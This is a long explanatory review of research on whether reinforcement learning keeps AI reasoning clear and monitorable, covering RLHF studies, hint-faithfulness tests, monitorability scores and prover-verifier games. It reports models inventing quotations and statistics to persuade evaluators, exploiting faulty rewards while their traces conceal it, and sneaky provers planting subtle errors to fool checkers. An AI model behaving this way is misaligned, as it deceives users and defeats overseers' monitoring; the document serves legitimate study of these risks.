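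In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people. In their reading task, a 7B version of Llama 2 had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argue for its choice. They tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about similar passages and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the outputs of two models.

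The other task was programming. The researchers had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they looked at how people checked programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests, which the researchers imitated by rewarding a program that passed the two easiest official tests.

For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They could read the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

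| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, but the evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14 points. In the first case, evaluators were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

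After training, the reading model supported its wrong answers with more convincing invented quotations and more consistent arguments. In one case, it made up economic statistics to support a wrong answer about open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its clearer structure made the mistake easy to find.

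The programming model's reward came from an automatic check with two tests, not from human preferences. This makes its training closer to RLVR with a weak checker, and the check gave no credit for readable code. The programming result is therefore weaker evidence against the claim that preferences keep text clear than it seems.

### A disputed experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported a bigger problem with the reading results. The training program cut each passage off after 482 tokens, which by GPT-4o's estimate made about 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward models received the question, the answers and the argument but not the passage, so they could not be used to check whether an answer was right. In a rerun of the original set-up, the trained model gave the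 same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the version that used the Chatbot Arena reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1, gave the model and the reward model the full passage, and let the model reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it stayed at about 50%. When they cut the passage again but kept the newer model, accuracy hovered near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

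Wen's team told Chandna and colleagues that it had left the information out deliberately, because real raters don't have time to check a long article for every answer. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions this design. They accept that raters' mistakes give models an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the experiment shows how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

That seems right. The original experiment fairly demonstrates that a model's arguments can improve without its answers improving when neither the model nor the reward has access to the correct answers. That access will sometimes be missing for hard research questions, but developers can usually provide it on a reading test.

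The repair also doesn't rule out the more worrying possibility, that a model's mistakes become harder to catch even as it becomes more accurate overall. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the repaired model's remaining errors are.

Work that doesn't use this set-up has also found misleading language after RLHF. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating after RLHF, a 48% increase. In the paper's Marketplace benchmark, the training also increased language that can be easy to read without being checkable: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true.

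### What a weaker reader can use

Even if raters sometimes accept persuasive mistakes, training on their preferences might still make correct solutions easier to use. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, by Dani Roytburg, Shreya Sridhar and Daphne Ippolito, offers a way to examine this. Its main measure, transfer utility, is how much a strong model's partial reasoning helps a weak one.

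The researchers collected 84,396 traces from 12 open reasoning models. The questions were 5,000 competition mathematics problems, 448 graduate-level science questions and 1,585 logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. To calculate transfer utility, they kept only problems that all the strong models had solved. They cut each trace at every third sentence and gave the question and the text before the cut to a small model, either Phi-3-Mini or Llama 3.2 1B, which continued from there. (Sullivan and Koller's readers, by contrast, never saw the question.)

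Let $\mu_T(x)$ be the share of small-model answers that are correct after the first $x$ percent of a trace by model $T$. First-order transfer utility is the average over all the points $X_T$ on the grid, which runs from 2% to 100% in steps of 2:

$$\mathrm{FOTU}(T)=\frac{1}{|X_T|}\sum_{x\in X_T}\mu_T(x)$$

If the small models are right 20% of the time throughout the first half of the trace and 80% throughout the second half, the score is 50%. A separate second-order score measures how evenly the points where the small models first get the answer are spread along the trace. It is low when everything important tends to come in the last few lines of the traces.

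| Model | Accuracy | Rank for shortness | Rank, first-order | Rank, second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 7 | 6 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 | 12 |
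| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 7 | 2 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the best-performing and most efficient models rank lowest for transfer. GPT-OSS-120B and Magistral fit this pattern. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate and least repetitive of the 12 models but came eleventh for transfer, and Magistral, whose traces were among the shortest, came last. But Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-R1 tied for third in accuracy and came first and third for transfer. The researchers report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and first-order transfer. The correlation based on the 12 overall ranks in the table is only about −0.17, which could easily be chance.

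Longer traces are much more strongly linked to higher first-order transfer, with a correlation of about 0.8 by the same ranks. On the mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 581 tokens and scored 35%, while Kimi-K2 averaged 2,164 and scored 60%. A likely reason is that a strong model can leave out steps that a weak reader needs.

Trace length and early answers could also explain the result. If a long trace reaches the answer a third of the way through and the rest is rechecking, most of the cuts will come after the answer has appeared. When the researchers left out every cut that already contained the answer, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.84 on average. Adjusting for length gave a correlation of 0.73. Length and early answers therefore seem to explain part of the result, but not all of it.

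Transfer also predicted checkability to some extent. When Phi-3-Mini judged complete solutions to mathematics problems that most of the strong models had got wrong, it caught 73% of Kimi-K2's wrong solutions but only 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's. On the science questions, however, this pattern disappeared after an adjustment for length, probably because a small model can't verify facts it doesn't know. When the researchers planted the errors in the mathematics traces, Llama 3.2 1B judged the high-transfer models' traces less accurately than the others.

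### Reward models and people

The researchers then compared transfer with the scores of two general reward models and of a third model that grades individual steps. On 1,761 problems that all 12 reasoning models had solved, the correlations between score and first-order transfer were −0.08, −0.09 and −0.05. These come from only 36 combinations of model and question set, which may be too few to detect a moderate relationship. But the correlations across individual traces were also close to zero, between −0.09 and +0.02.

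One of the reward models was the 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 that Yin and colleagues used for training. Its scores did correlate with the second-order measure, at 0.44, but short traces tend to do well on that measure, so the reward model may simply have favoured concise writing.

This is a good reason not to rely on a reward model to keep traces usable, but it shows much less about people. Such reward models learn mainly from comparisons of finished responses, so a raw trace thousands of tokens long is unlike most of their training data. Raters may care about missing steps in ways the reward model did not learn. The readers in the experiment were also small language models, which seem to benefit from long, repetitive text that a person might give up on. Roytburg and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

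In Wen and colleagues' study, the programming evaluators' verdicts correlated at 0.49 with whether the program was correct and at 0.63 with one another. If each person's mistakes were independent, two people's verdicts would correlate at only about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24, so the evaluators must have been making many of the same mistakes. Independent mistakes would mostly cancel out over a large set of comparisons, but a reward model can learn shared mistakes, and a language model can then exploit them.

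For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained the same starting models on correctness alone. They rewarded the right answer in the reading task and code that passed every official test in the programming task. Evaluators judged the outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness improved, and people's tendency to accept wrong outputs rose much less than it had under the other rewards.

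The correctness reward's effect on clarity depended on the task. In the reading task, it didn't reward the model for its arguments, which were so unconvincing that evaluators often answered "unsure". In prover-verifier terms, the correctness reward probably reduced completeness, because people hesitated over right answers, whereas the preference-based rewards had reduced soundness, because people accepted more wrong ones. In programming, the correctness reward made evaluators more confident and better calibrated.

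The programming result is the opposite of what Kirchner and colleagues found on grade-school mathematics, where training for correctness made solutions harder to judge. Differences between the tests could explain this. The programming evaluators had far more time than OpenAI's contractors and could run the code. A program also has to work, which limits how garbled it can become, whereas the text before a final number can contain anything.

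Generalising from this comparison to current reasoning models would be risky. The models compared had only 7 billion parameters and wrote no separate trace, and the cuts that Chandna and colleagues found in the training data may also have affected these runs.

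## The view that the starting model and the data are to blame, not the reward

The third view is that the reward can only favour some of the texts a model already tends to write, and that those texts depend on the starting model, the training problems and the developer's other choices. This could explain why training for correctness made solutions to grade-school problems harder to judge but made programs easier to judge.

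Under GRPO, clear writing becomes more common if clear attempts are right more often than unclear ones, which may well be the case for a model that learned mathematics from textbooks and worked solutions. A model that writes "subtract the 6 numbers counted twice" is probably less likely to forget to subtract the 6 than one that writes "six dup". *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2026) argues that RLVR encourages correct reasoning even though it scores only answers.

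*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how much can depend on the starting model. Certain models became much better at mathematics under RLVR even when the reward had little, no or negative correlation with the right answer. The training probably drew out abilities that those models already had. That result is about accuracy, though, and might not hold for clarity.

If the third view is right, changing the starting model or the data while keeping the reward the same should change how readable and informative the reasoning becomes. Changing only the reward should matter much less. Researchers have now tried both kinds of change.

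### Whether a trace mentions a hint

In April 2025, Anthropic tested whether reasoning traces include what led a model to its answer. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A or fake metadata containing an answer. When the models used the hint, Claude's traces referred to it 25% of the time and R1's 39%. The traces that left the hint out were substantially longer on average, so a preference for short answers doesn't explain the omission.

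Anthropic suspected that the models hardly needed their traces for these questions, and that training on harder problems might make them rely on their traces more and so mention hints more often. So it trained an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems, rewarding only the outcome. Faithfulness rose at first, by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another. It then levelled off and, even with much more training, never went above 28% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, or 20% on GPQA. If the relative gains were measured at those maximums, faithfulness started between 12% and 20% and rose by only 6 to 11 percentage points.

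The exact faithfulness scores are uncertain. A later replication attempt, posted on LessWrong, scored R1's traces as far more faithful than Anthropic had, but the score came close to Anthropic's when an older model, Claude 3 Opus, judged the same traces. The rise in faithfulness during training is probably more reliable than the scores themselves, provided the same judge marked every checkpoint. It suggests that outcome-only training on hard problems didn't make the traces less faithful, although it didn't make them very faithful either.

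### The "free gift" and its conditions

Some researchers call this kind of early improvement a "free gift" because it happens without being explicitly rewarded. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) studies when it appears. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from a trace what is driving the model's behaviour, which requires the trace to be legible and faithful.

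Most of their tests also used hints, but these hints always pointed to a wrong answer. A monitor, usually the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, saw the hint and the trace and decided whether the hint had influenced the answer. The score, which runs from 0 to 1, is

$$\text{g-mean}^2=\text{TPR}\times\sqrt{\text{TNR}_{\text{hint}}\times\text{TNR}_{\text{no hint}}}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) measures how often the monitor flags attempts that followed the hint. The two true negative rates (TNRs) measure how often it does not flag other attempts, one with a hint in the prompt and one without. A monitor that flags everything has TNRs of 0, so it scores 0.

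The TPR is adjusted for attempts that would have reached the hinted answer without the hint. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 40% of the time with the hint and 10% without it. The hint then accounts for 75% of the hinted answers given with it, so the monitor needs to flag only 75% of them to get a TPR of 1. If it flags 60%, its TPR is 0.6 / 0.75, or 0.8. If it also leaves unflagged 90% of the attempts it shouldn't flag, the final score is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

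Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5B model distilled from R1 for 800 steps each. The reward was always correctness plus a small format bonus. Only the problems varied, covering mathematics, code, science or instruction following, which here means requests whose constraints a program can check. The gains below are averages over both models on the science tests, the code tests and some of the general tests.

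| Training problems | Best gain, steps 0–300 | Further gain, steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Each early figure compares the best checkpoint from the first 300 steps with the starting model, so random variation alone would produce some gain. The differences between rows are harder to explain this way. Qwen3-4B trained on science even became slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less monitorable on code.

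Adding instruction-following problems to the mixture raised Qwen3-4B's peak score from 0.54 to 0.63 and the smaller model's from 0.42 to 0.50. Training on them afterwards instead raised the peaks to 0.64 and 0.57, but those runs lasted 1,200 steps rather than 800. Training on instruction-following problems alone was less reliable. The smaller model peaked at 0.39, below the 0.42 it reached on the mixture without them, and its performance on other tasks fell substantially.

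The developer's choices of response length and problem difficulty also mattered. When Xiong and colleagues trained the smaller model on mathematics with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response, its average score was 0.36. Doubling the limit lowered the score to 0.29, although accuracy improved slightly. The score was 0.39 after training on easy problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones. The researchers suspect that the model succeeded too rarely on hard problems to develop consistent behavior. This fits Sullivan and Koller's expectation that reasoning suffers most on tasks a model can't yet do.

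The gains could also come from the model referring to its prompt more often, which would make it mention more hints even if its answer doesn't depend on its reasoning. Xiong and colleagues looked at attention, the weights that control how much the model draws on each earlier token. They found that higher monitorability went with more attention to the prompt, but often with less attention from the answer to the reasoning trace. They warn that this could create a "false sense of monitorability".

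To check, they changed the conclusion at the end of a trace and saw whether the answer changed too. For Qwen3-4B, the results agreed well with the hint scores on most tasks. Agreement was less consistent for the smaller model, so some of its gain may not reflect more faithful reasoning.

The weak KL penalties in the drift argument may matter less than they seem to. A study listed by MATS, an AI safety research programme, found that KL and length penalties had no consistent effect on monitorability after controlling for accuracy. Penalising a model whenever the monitor succeeded made its traces less informative, but directly rewarding monitorability didn't reliably improve it.

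### Traces that the model doesn't need

A hint test measures together whether the model uses its trace and whether a reader could use it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, by Qinan Yu, Alexa Tartaglini and colleagues, measures them separately.

Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is about the model's own use of the trace. The researchers cut the trace after each token and force the model to answer early. Let $p_k$ be the probability it gives to its eventual answer after $k$ tokens, and $p_T$ the probability after the whole trace. Then

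$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. Suppose a model is counting the 1s in a binary number, and we measure its probability for the final answer at four evenly spaced points. If the probability is 10% at the first three points and 100% at the last, the CIR is about 0.39 (using natural logarithms). If it is already 95% at the first three points, the CIR is about 0.01, because the model's answer was nearly fixed before it wrote anything.

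Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) tests whether a reader needs the question to get an answer from the trace. The researchers delete the stated answer from the trace and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. For the equation 91a + 101 = 2103, the trace "subtract 101 to get 91a = 2002, then divide by 91" leads to 22 even without the question, so it scores 1. The trace "isolate a and solve" doesn't include the equation, so it should score 0.

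Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 kinds of puzzles and short problems. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 of the 40. Scores before and after training had rank correlations of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. Such correlations would be expected if the starting model matters, but they may also arise because some tasks suit written reasoning better than others.

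The researchers then trained the model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, answering directly was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average. Where either measure had ended high, reasoning first was 18 points better. So the traces became uninformative mostly on tasks where the model could do without them. In an extreme case, Llama 3.2 3B learned to solve a number puzzle with a trace that read only "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions. Such traces are legible, unlike the garbled reasoning in OpenAI's models, but uninformative.

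CIR and SR rose reliably only on puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, where accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR went from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

However, a trace can do well on these measures and still be wrong. The paper illustrates the improvement on MATH with a solution to a problem about the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. The region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. The trained model describes the wrong region, a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which also has an area of 4.5. A reader could easily get the answer from this trace, and the checker would give it full marks.

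### A few good examples, or a different reward

Yu and colleagues next reran eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, changing only the starting model. Before RLVR, they used SFT to train the model on a few traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, which they had prompted to explain each solution as if to a student. The approximate scores after RLVR were as follows.

| Example traces | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
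|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.50 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

This is the best evidence for the third view. With the same reward but a slightly different starting model, both measures rose during RLVR instead of collapsing. Accuracy also improved, from about 30% without examples to 50–63% with the larger sets. But the examples taught methods as well as a way of writing, so the experiment doesn't show that a clearer style alone would have the same effect.

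The researchers also tried the opposite, keeping the original starting model and adding either CIR or SR to the correctness reward. Each addition generally improved both measures, and final accuracy stayed about the same. SR still rose under a stricter version that removed paraphrases of the question from the trace, so the model wasn't just repeating the question to help the reader.

That result counts against the view that the reward was not to blame. Either a better starting model or a better reward was enough to prevent the collapse, so the collapse required weaknesses in both.

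Models trained with the added rewards also produced flawed reasoning. On a puzzle about rearranging a string of 1s and 0s, a model trained for CIR filled two lists with seemingly arbitrary numbers and answered 557. A model trained for SR counted 10 swaps for each of two possible patterns, then concluded the minimum was −1. The first answer may have depended on the numbers in the trace, and a reader can easily find the second answer, but neither trace is a sound explanation.

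### How typical the strange traces are

None of these experiments produced anything like "marinade" or "disclaim disclaim". Some LessWrong writers argue that such language gets too much attention because people share only the strangest examples. One suggested that the published traces from o3 and its successors might be the oddest one in a thousand.

Another participant replied with word counts. In o3's traces on GPQA, "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as frequent as in ordinary web text. In OpenAI's alignment tests, "Redwood" appeared up to 0.35 times per 1,000 reasoning tokens. The first writer conceded that the odd words were very common, but still thought the quoted passages were unrepresentative. A researcher involved in the counts answered that the study had almost always paired its chosen examples with randomly selected ones. The counts show how often the words appeared in those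 models' traces, but not how hard a typical trace is to follow.

A better version of the argument concerns OpenAI specifically. One participant had read traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and several other model families, and found them all much closer to ordinary English than o3's. Some of those models were more capable than o3 or had probably received more reinforcement learning, so if the reward alone produced strange language, they should show it too. But in the comments on *Towards a typology of strange LLM chains of thought*, Jose, who reported illegible traces from R1 and QwQ, says that Grok 4 also writes strange ones.

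Defenders of the drift argument reply that other developers may have trained their models to write clean traces. DeepSeek did try this, according to a passage from its R1 paper quoted in the same comments. It added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language, which slightly lowered performance. But undisclosed countermeasures are a poor general explanation, because if strange traces support the drift argument and clean ones only show that somebody intervened, no trace could count against it.

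Evidence from inside a training run avoids this problem. Another comment on the typology post quotes Meta's report on its coding model CWM. Gibberish usually earned lower rewards and became less common early in training, but it could increase later if some gibberish attempts succeeded. This resembles the early gains and later plateaus in monitorability. The example also comes from outside OpenAI, though the quoted passage gives no figures.

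According to the researcher who defended the word counts, o3's loops of repeated words grew mainly during later safety training, which used SFT on the traces. If so, imitation made the most notorious passages worse, and the reward better explains the new vocabulary and shifts in meaning that appeared earlier.

Training data can also explain text that looks like a newly invented code. One LessWrong writer examined traces from DeepSeek V3.2, whose training penalised long traces, and found that the model shortened animal names. "Dog" became "Dg", which takes two tokens instead of one. A passage of this shorthand took 92 tokens, compared with 89 for the same passage in full words. The traces also contained a Chinese typing error, in which one character was replaced by another with the same pronunciation. The model doesn't type, so it probably learned both habits from people's hurried notes, though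 the length penalty may have encouraged the shorthand.

### When the reward and the request conflict

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, ran the most important test of the third view. They kept the starting models and the prompts the same and changed only the reward. They gave one copy of each model a reward that matched the request and the other a reward for something else: exceeding a word limit, preferring Gemini's responses to Claude's when people liked them equally, or writing code that passed some tests but not all.

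The three open models learned to exploit the faulty rewards and did so in 87% of attempts on average, compared with 5% for the control copies. Their traces rarely revealed this. A monitor flagged only 18% of the exploiting attempts, and the average score on the measure used by Xiong and colleagues was 0.13. In the word-limit task, a model could plan in its trace to stay within the limit and then write three times as much.

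Anthropic had seen the same thing when it rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often made up a justification for the wrong answer instead.

These rewards were deliberately perverse. An accurate checker would not create the same conflict, but real checkers have gaps, which the coding task imitates. The conflict also didn't have to be explicit. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, the average monitorability score hardly changed (0.19 compared with 0.21).

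Their repair left the faulty reward in place. They had a language model infer from earlier attempts what was being rewarded, added that description to half of the prompts during a new run, and trained the model to write similar traces without it. The monitor then caught 85% of the attempts that exploited the reward, although it also raised more false alarms about some correctly trained models. One coding trace now included the line "We need to produce buggy solution". Changing the reward had been enough to make the traces misleading, but they became much more informative when only the data changed.

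That leaves a narrower claim against the reward. A faulty reward can produce readable reasoning that hides what the model is doing, however well the starting model writes. Garbled language is harder to blame on the reward alone, since Qwen's reasoning stayed legible in Sullivan and Koller's experiment while Llama's and Gemma's did not. An answer-only reward allows reasoning to become garbled without making it inevitable. A few dozen good examples prevented a collapse in a 3B model on eight kinds of puzzle, but nobody has shown whether they would do the same over a much longer frontier training run.

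## The view that clarity and correctness should be trained together

Supporters of the fourth view want the reward itself to favour clear solutions, rather than relying on good examples alone. The rewards for causal importance and sufficiency in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* are simple versions of this idea. In the most ambitious version, the prover-verifier game, Kirchner and colleagues trained a large model to write solutions that a much smaller one could check.

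The small model stands in for a human reader, and using it costs far less than paying people to judge every solution. The gap in ability between the two models also resembles the gap between people and models in a future where people have to check mathematics they couldn't have done themselves.

### The rules of the game

The prover writes solutions, and the verifier model scores each one from 0 (certainly wrong) to 1 (certainly right). The prover is rewarded most for solutions that the verifier model accepts and that are correct, if the prompt assigns it the helpful role, or wrong, if the prompt assigns it the sneaky role. Training in the helpful role aims at completeness, while the sneaky role tests soundness.

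Let $v$ be the verifier model's score, and let $q$ be 1 if the solution fits the role and 0 if it doesn't. In the theoretical version of the game, the prover's reward $r(v,q)$ has to meet two conditions:

$$r(v_1,1)>r(v_2,0)\ \text{ for all } v_1,v_2, \qquad r(v_1,1)>r(v_2,1)\ \text{ whenever } v_1>v_2$$

A solution that fits the role therefore always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, however convincing the other is. Among solutions that fit, the more convincing one gets the higher reward.

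The verifier model moves first, choosing a way of scoring that takes into account that the prover will respond with whatever earns the most. If no player can gain by changing strategy, the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium. Kirchner and colleagues prove that a pair of prover and verifier model belongs to such an equilibrium if and only if it is perfectly complete and sound.

The proof is short. If the verifier model gave a good score to some wrong solution, the sneaky prover would submit it, and the verifier model would have a higher loss than if it had scored accurately. If the helpful prover submitted a wrong solution, it could get a higher reward by switching to a correct one.

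The theorem assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, and its proof relies on a verifier model that makes no errors. Real networks meet neither condition, and training is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium even if one exists.

A complete and sound verifier model doesn't guarantee clear writing either. A verifier that could solve every problem by itself would be complete and sound if it just compared the last number with its own answer. It would accept "fifteen-ones six dup, wait no ok minus, 47" as readily as the tidy solution. The pressure to write clearly has to come from the verifier being too weak to judge the answer without the working.

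### Training in rounds

The researchers used the same kind of grade-school problems as in their correctness-only baseline, including 100,000 that ChatGPT generated. They gave half to the prover and half to the verifier model, so the two never trained on the same problem. In the main run, the verifier model had a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

Each round starts with the verifier model. It learns from an equal mixture of right and wrong solutions, which the answer key has labelled. In slightly simplified notation, its loss is

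$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(V(x,z^+)-V(x,z^-)\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(x,z)^2\big]$$

where $z^+$ is a correct solution to problem $x$, $z^-$ is a wrong one, and $V$ is a score that can now take any value. (The paper's printed formula omits the minus sign.) The first term is the same as a reward model's loss in RLHF, except that the answer key picks the winner instead of a person. If the correct solution scores 1 point higher than the wrong one, this term is 0.31, and if it scores 1 point lower, the term is 1.31. The second term keeps scores close to 0, since adding 10 to every score would leave the first term unchanged.

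The prover then trains against this verifier with PPO, and each prompt randomly assigns it one of the roles. The sneaky prompt instructs the model to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer and not to point it out.

In the next round, both models restart from their initial weights. The only change is that the verifier model's training data now includes solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds, so each new verifier model is trained on misleading solutions from one more sneaky prover.

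### The reward that worked best

For each batch of solutions to a problem, the researchers subtracted the average score to get $V'$. The reward they found most effective was

$$R=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution fits the role}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it doesn't}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0\end{cases}$$

Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions with scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2. Their average is 0, so $V'$ equals the score for each solution. The table compares this reward with three others from the same paper.

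| Helpful solution | Score | Best reward | Correctness first | Score only | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, convincing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong, convincing | 1 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct, unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | −2 | −1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

Under the best reward, the correct but unconvincing solution gets −1, the same as the wrong ones. A wrong solution that scored 0.3 above average would get −0.3, a higher reward than the correct one. This outcome violates the first condition of the theorem.

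This is one possible source of the legibility tax. If the prover can solve a hard problem only with a method that the small verifier model can't follow, its correct solution is scored as a failure, and training makes the prover use that method less often.

The correctness-first reward avoids this problem, but training with it went badly. The helpful and sneaky provers developed distinct styles, which a very small model could tell apart throughout training. Helpful solutions are mostly right and sneaky ones mostly wrong, so a verifier could do well by recognising the style instead of checking the mathematics. With the preferred reward, the styles were easy to separate in the first round but nearly indistinguishable in the last. The researchers didn't test the correctness-first solutions on people, so it's unclear whether that reward would have given a better trade-off.

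Rewarding the score alone is closest to ordinary RLHF. With this reward, the prover eventually learned to exploit the verifier model, and its accuracy fell below 20%. This generally took longer in later rounds, and some of the larger verifier models were not exploited during the full 8,000 steps. But a pilot study found that people did not get significantly better at judging the solutions.

### Readers recover, but accuracy suffers

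Over successive rounds with the best reward, the helpful prover became more accurate, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, although it solved many more problems. Its accuracy in the paper's charts was roughly 60%, compared with roughly 80% for correctness-only training, so the legibility tax in this experiment was about 20 percentage points.

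The verifier models also became harder to fool. The researchers trained new sneaky provers, separate from the helpful one, to attack them. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, some attacks succeeded in the first round, but none in later rounds succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it had a thousandth, some attacks kept succeeding until the fifth round.

Meanwhile, the sneaky solutions became more subtle. An early one contains the error 45 + 90 = 110. A later one correctly adds the areas of three rooms to get 1,150 square feet, but then divides by the 400 square feet that a gallon of paint covers and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounds up to four gallons instead of three, so each of the two flatmates pays $100 instead of $75.

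In a pilot with ten contractors, people found these later solutions harder to judge. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results, but the finding is still a reason for caution. The main study tested people on the helpful prover's honest mistakes, and judging those better doesn't mean that people can catch deliberate deception.

Training went similarly when the verifier model had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute, but it became unstable at a ten-thousandth. When asked for the age of a girl's father, one prover wrote several sentences about defining "useful notations", calculated that 3 × 5 = 190 dollars, and gave the final answer that he had paid 385 dollars.

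Training with a verifier model as large as the prover also failed. The prover solved problems well, but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier model didn't become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. A strong verifier model may also need less help from the written solution. They can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause in either case.

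A different set-up might have a smaller legibility tax. The helpful prover's accuracy was still improving in later rounds, though it dropped at the end of each round, possibly because the two roles shared the same weights. The prover also could not work privately before writing its solution, which *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) suggests may be another main cause of the tax.

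### How DeepSeek made R1 more readable

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without supervised fine-tuning, on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's reasoning traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek suspects that the mixing came from the base model, which had learned mostly from text in those two languages. This fits the view that the starting model matters, although the mixing also grew during reinforcement learning when the reward didn't account for it.

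For R1, DeepSeek started again from R1-Zero's base model and first trained it on thousands of readable examples. To make them, DeepSeek sampled several R1-Zero traces for each question and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. R1 wrote "I" more often, whereas R1-Zero had tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek says it mainly wanted to give users a better experience, and warns that the style may lead people to trust the model more than they should.

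In the next stage, RLVR, DeepSeek added the share of words in the target language to the correctness reward. Suppose two attempts are right and two are wrong, and in each pair one is entirely in English and the other is 80% English. Leaving out the format score, the rewards are 2.0 and 1.8 for the right attempts and 1.0 and 0.8 for the wrong ones. The GRPO advantages are about +1.18 and +0.78 for the right attempts, and −0.78 and −1.18 for the wrong ones. Correctness still matters most, but the correct answer in mixed language now gets less credit than the one in English.

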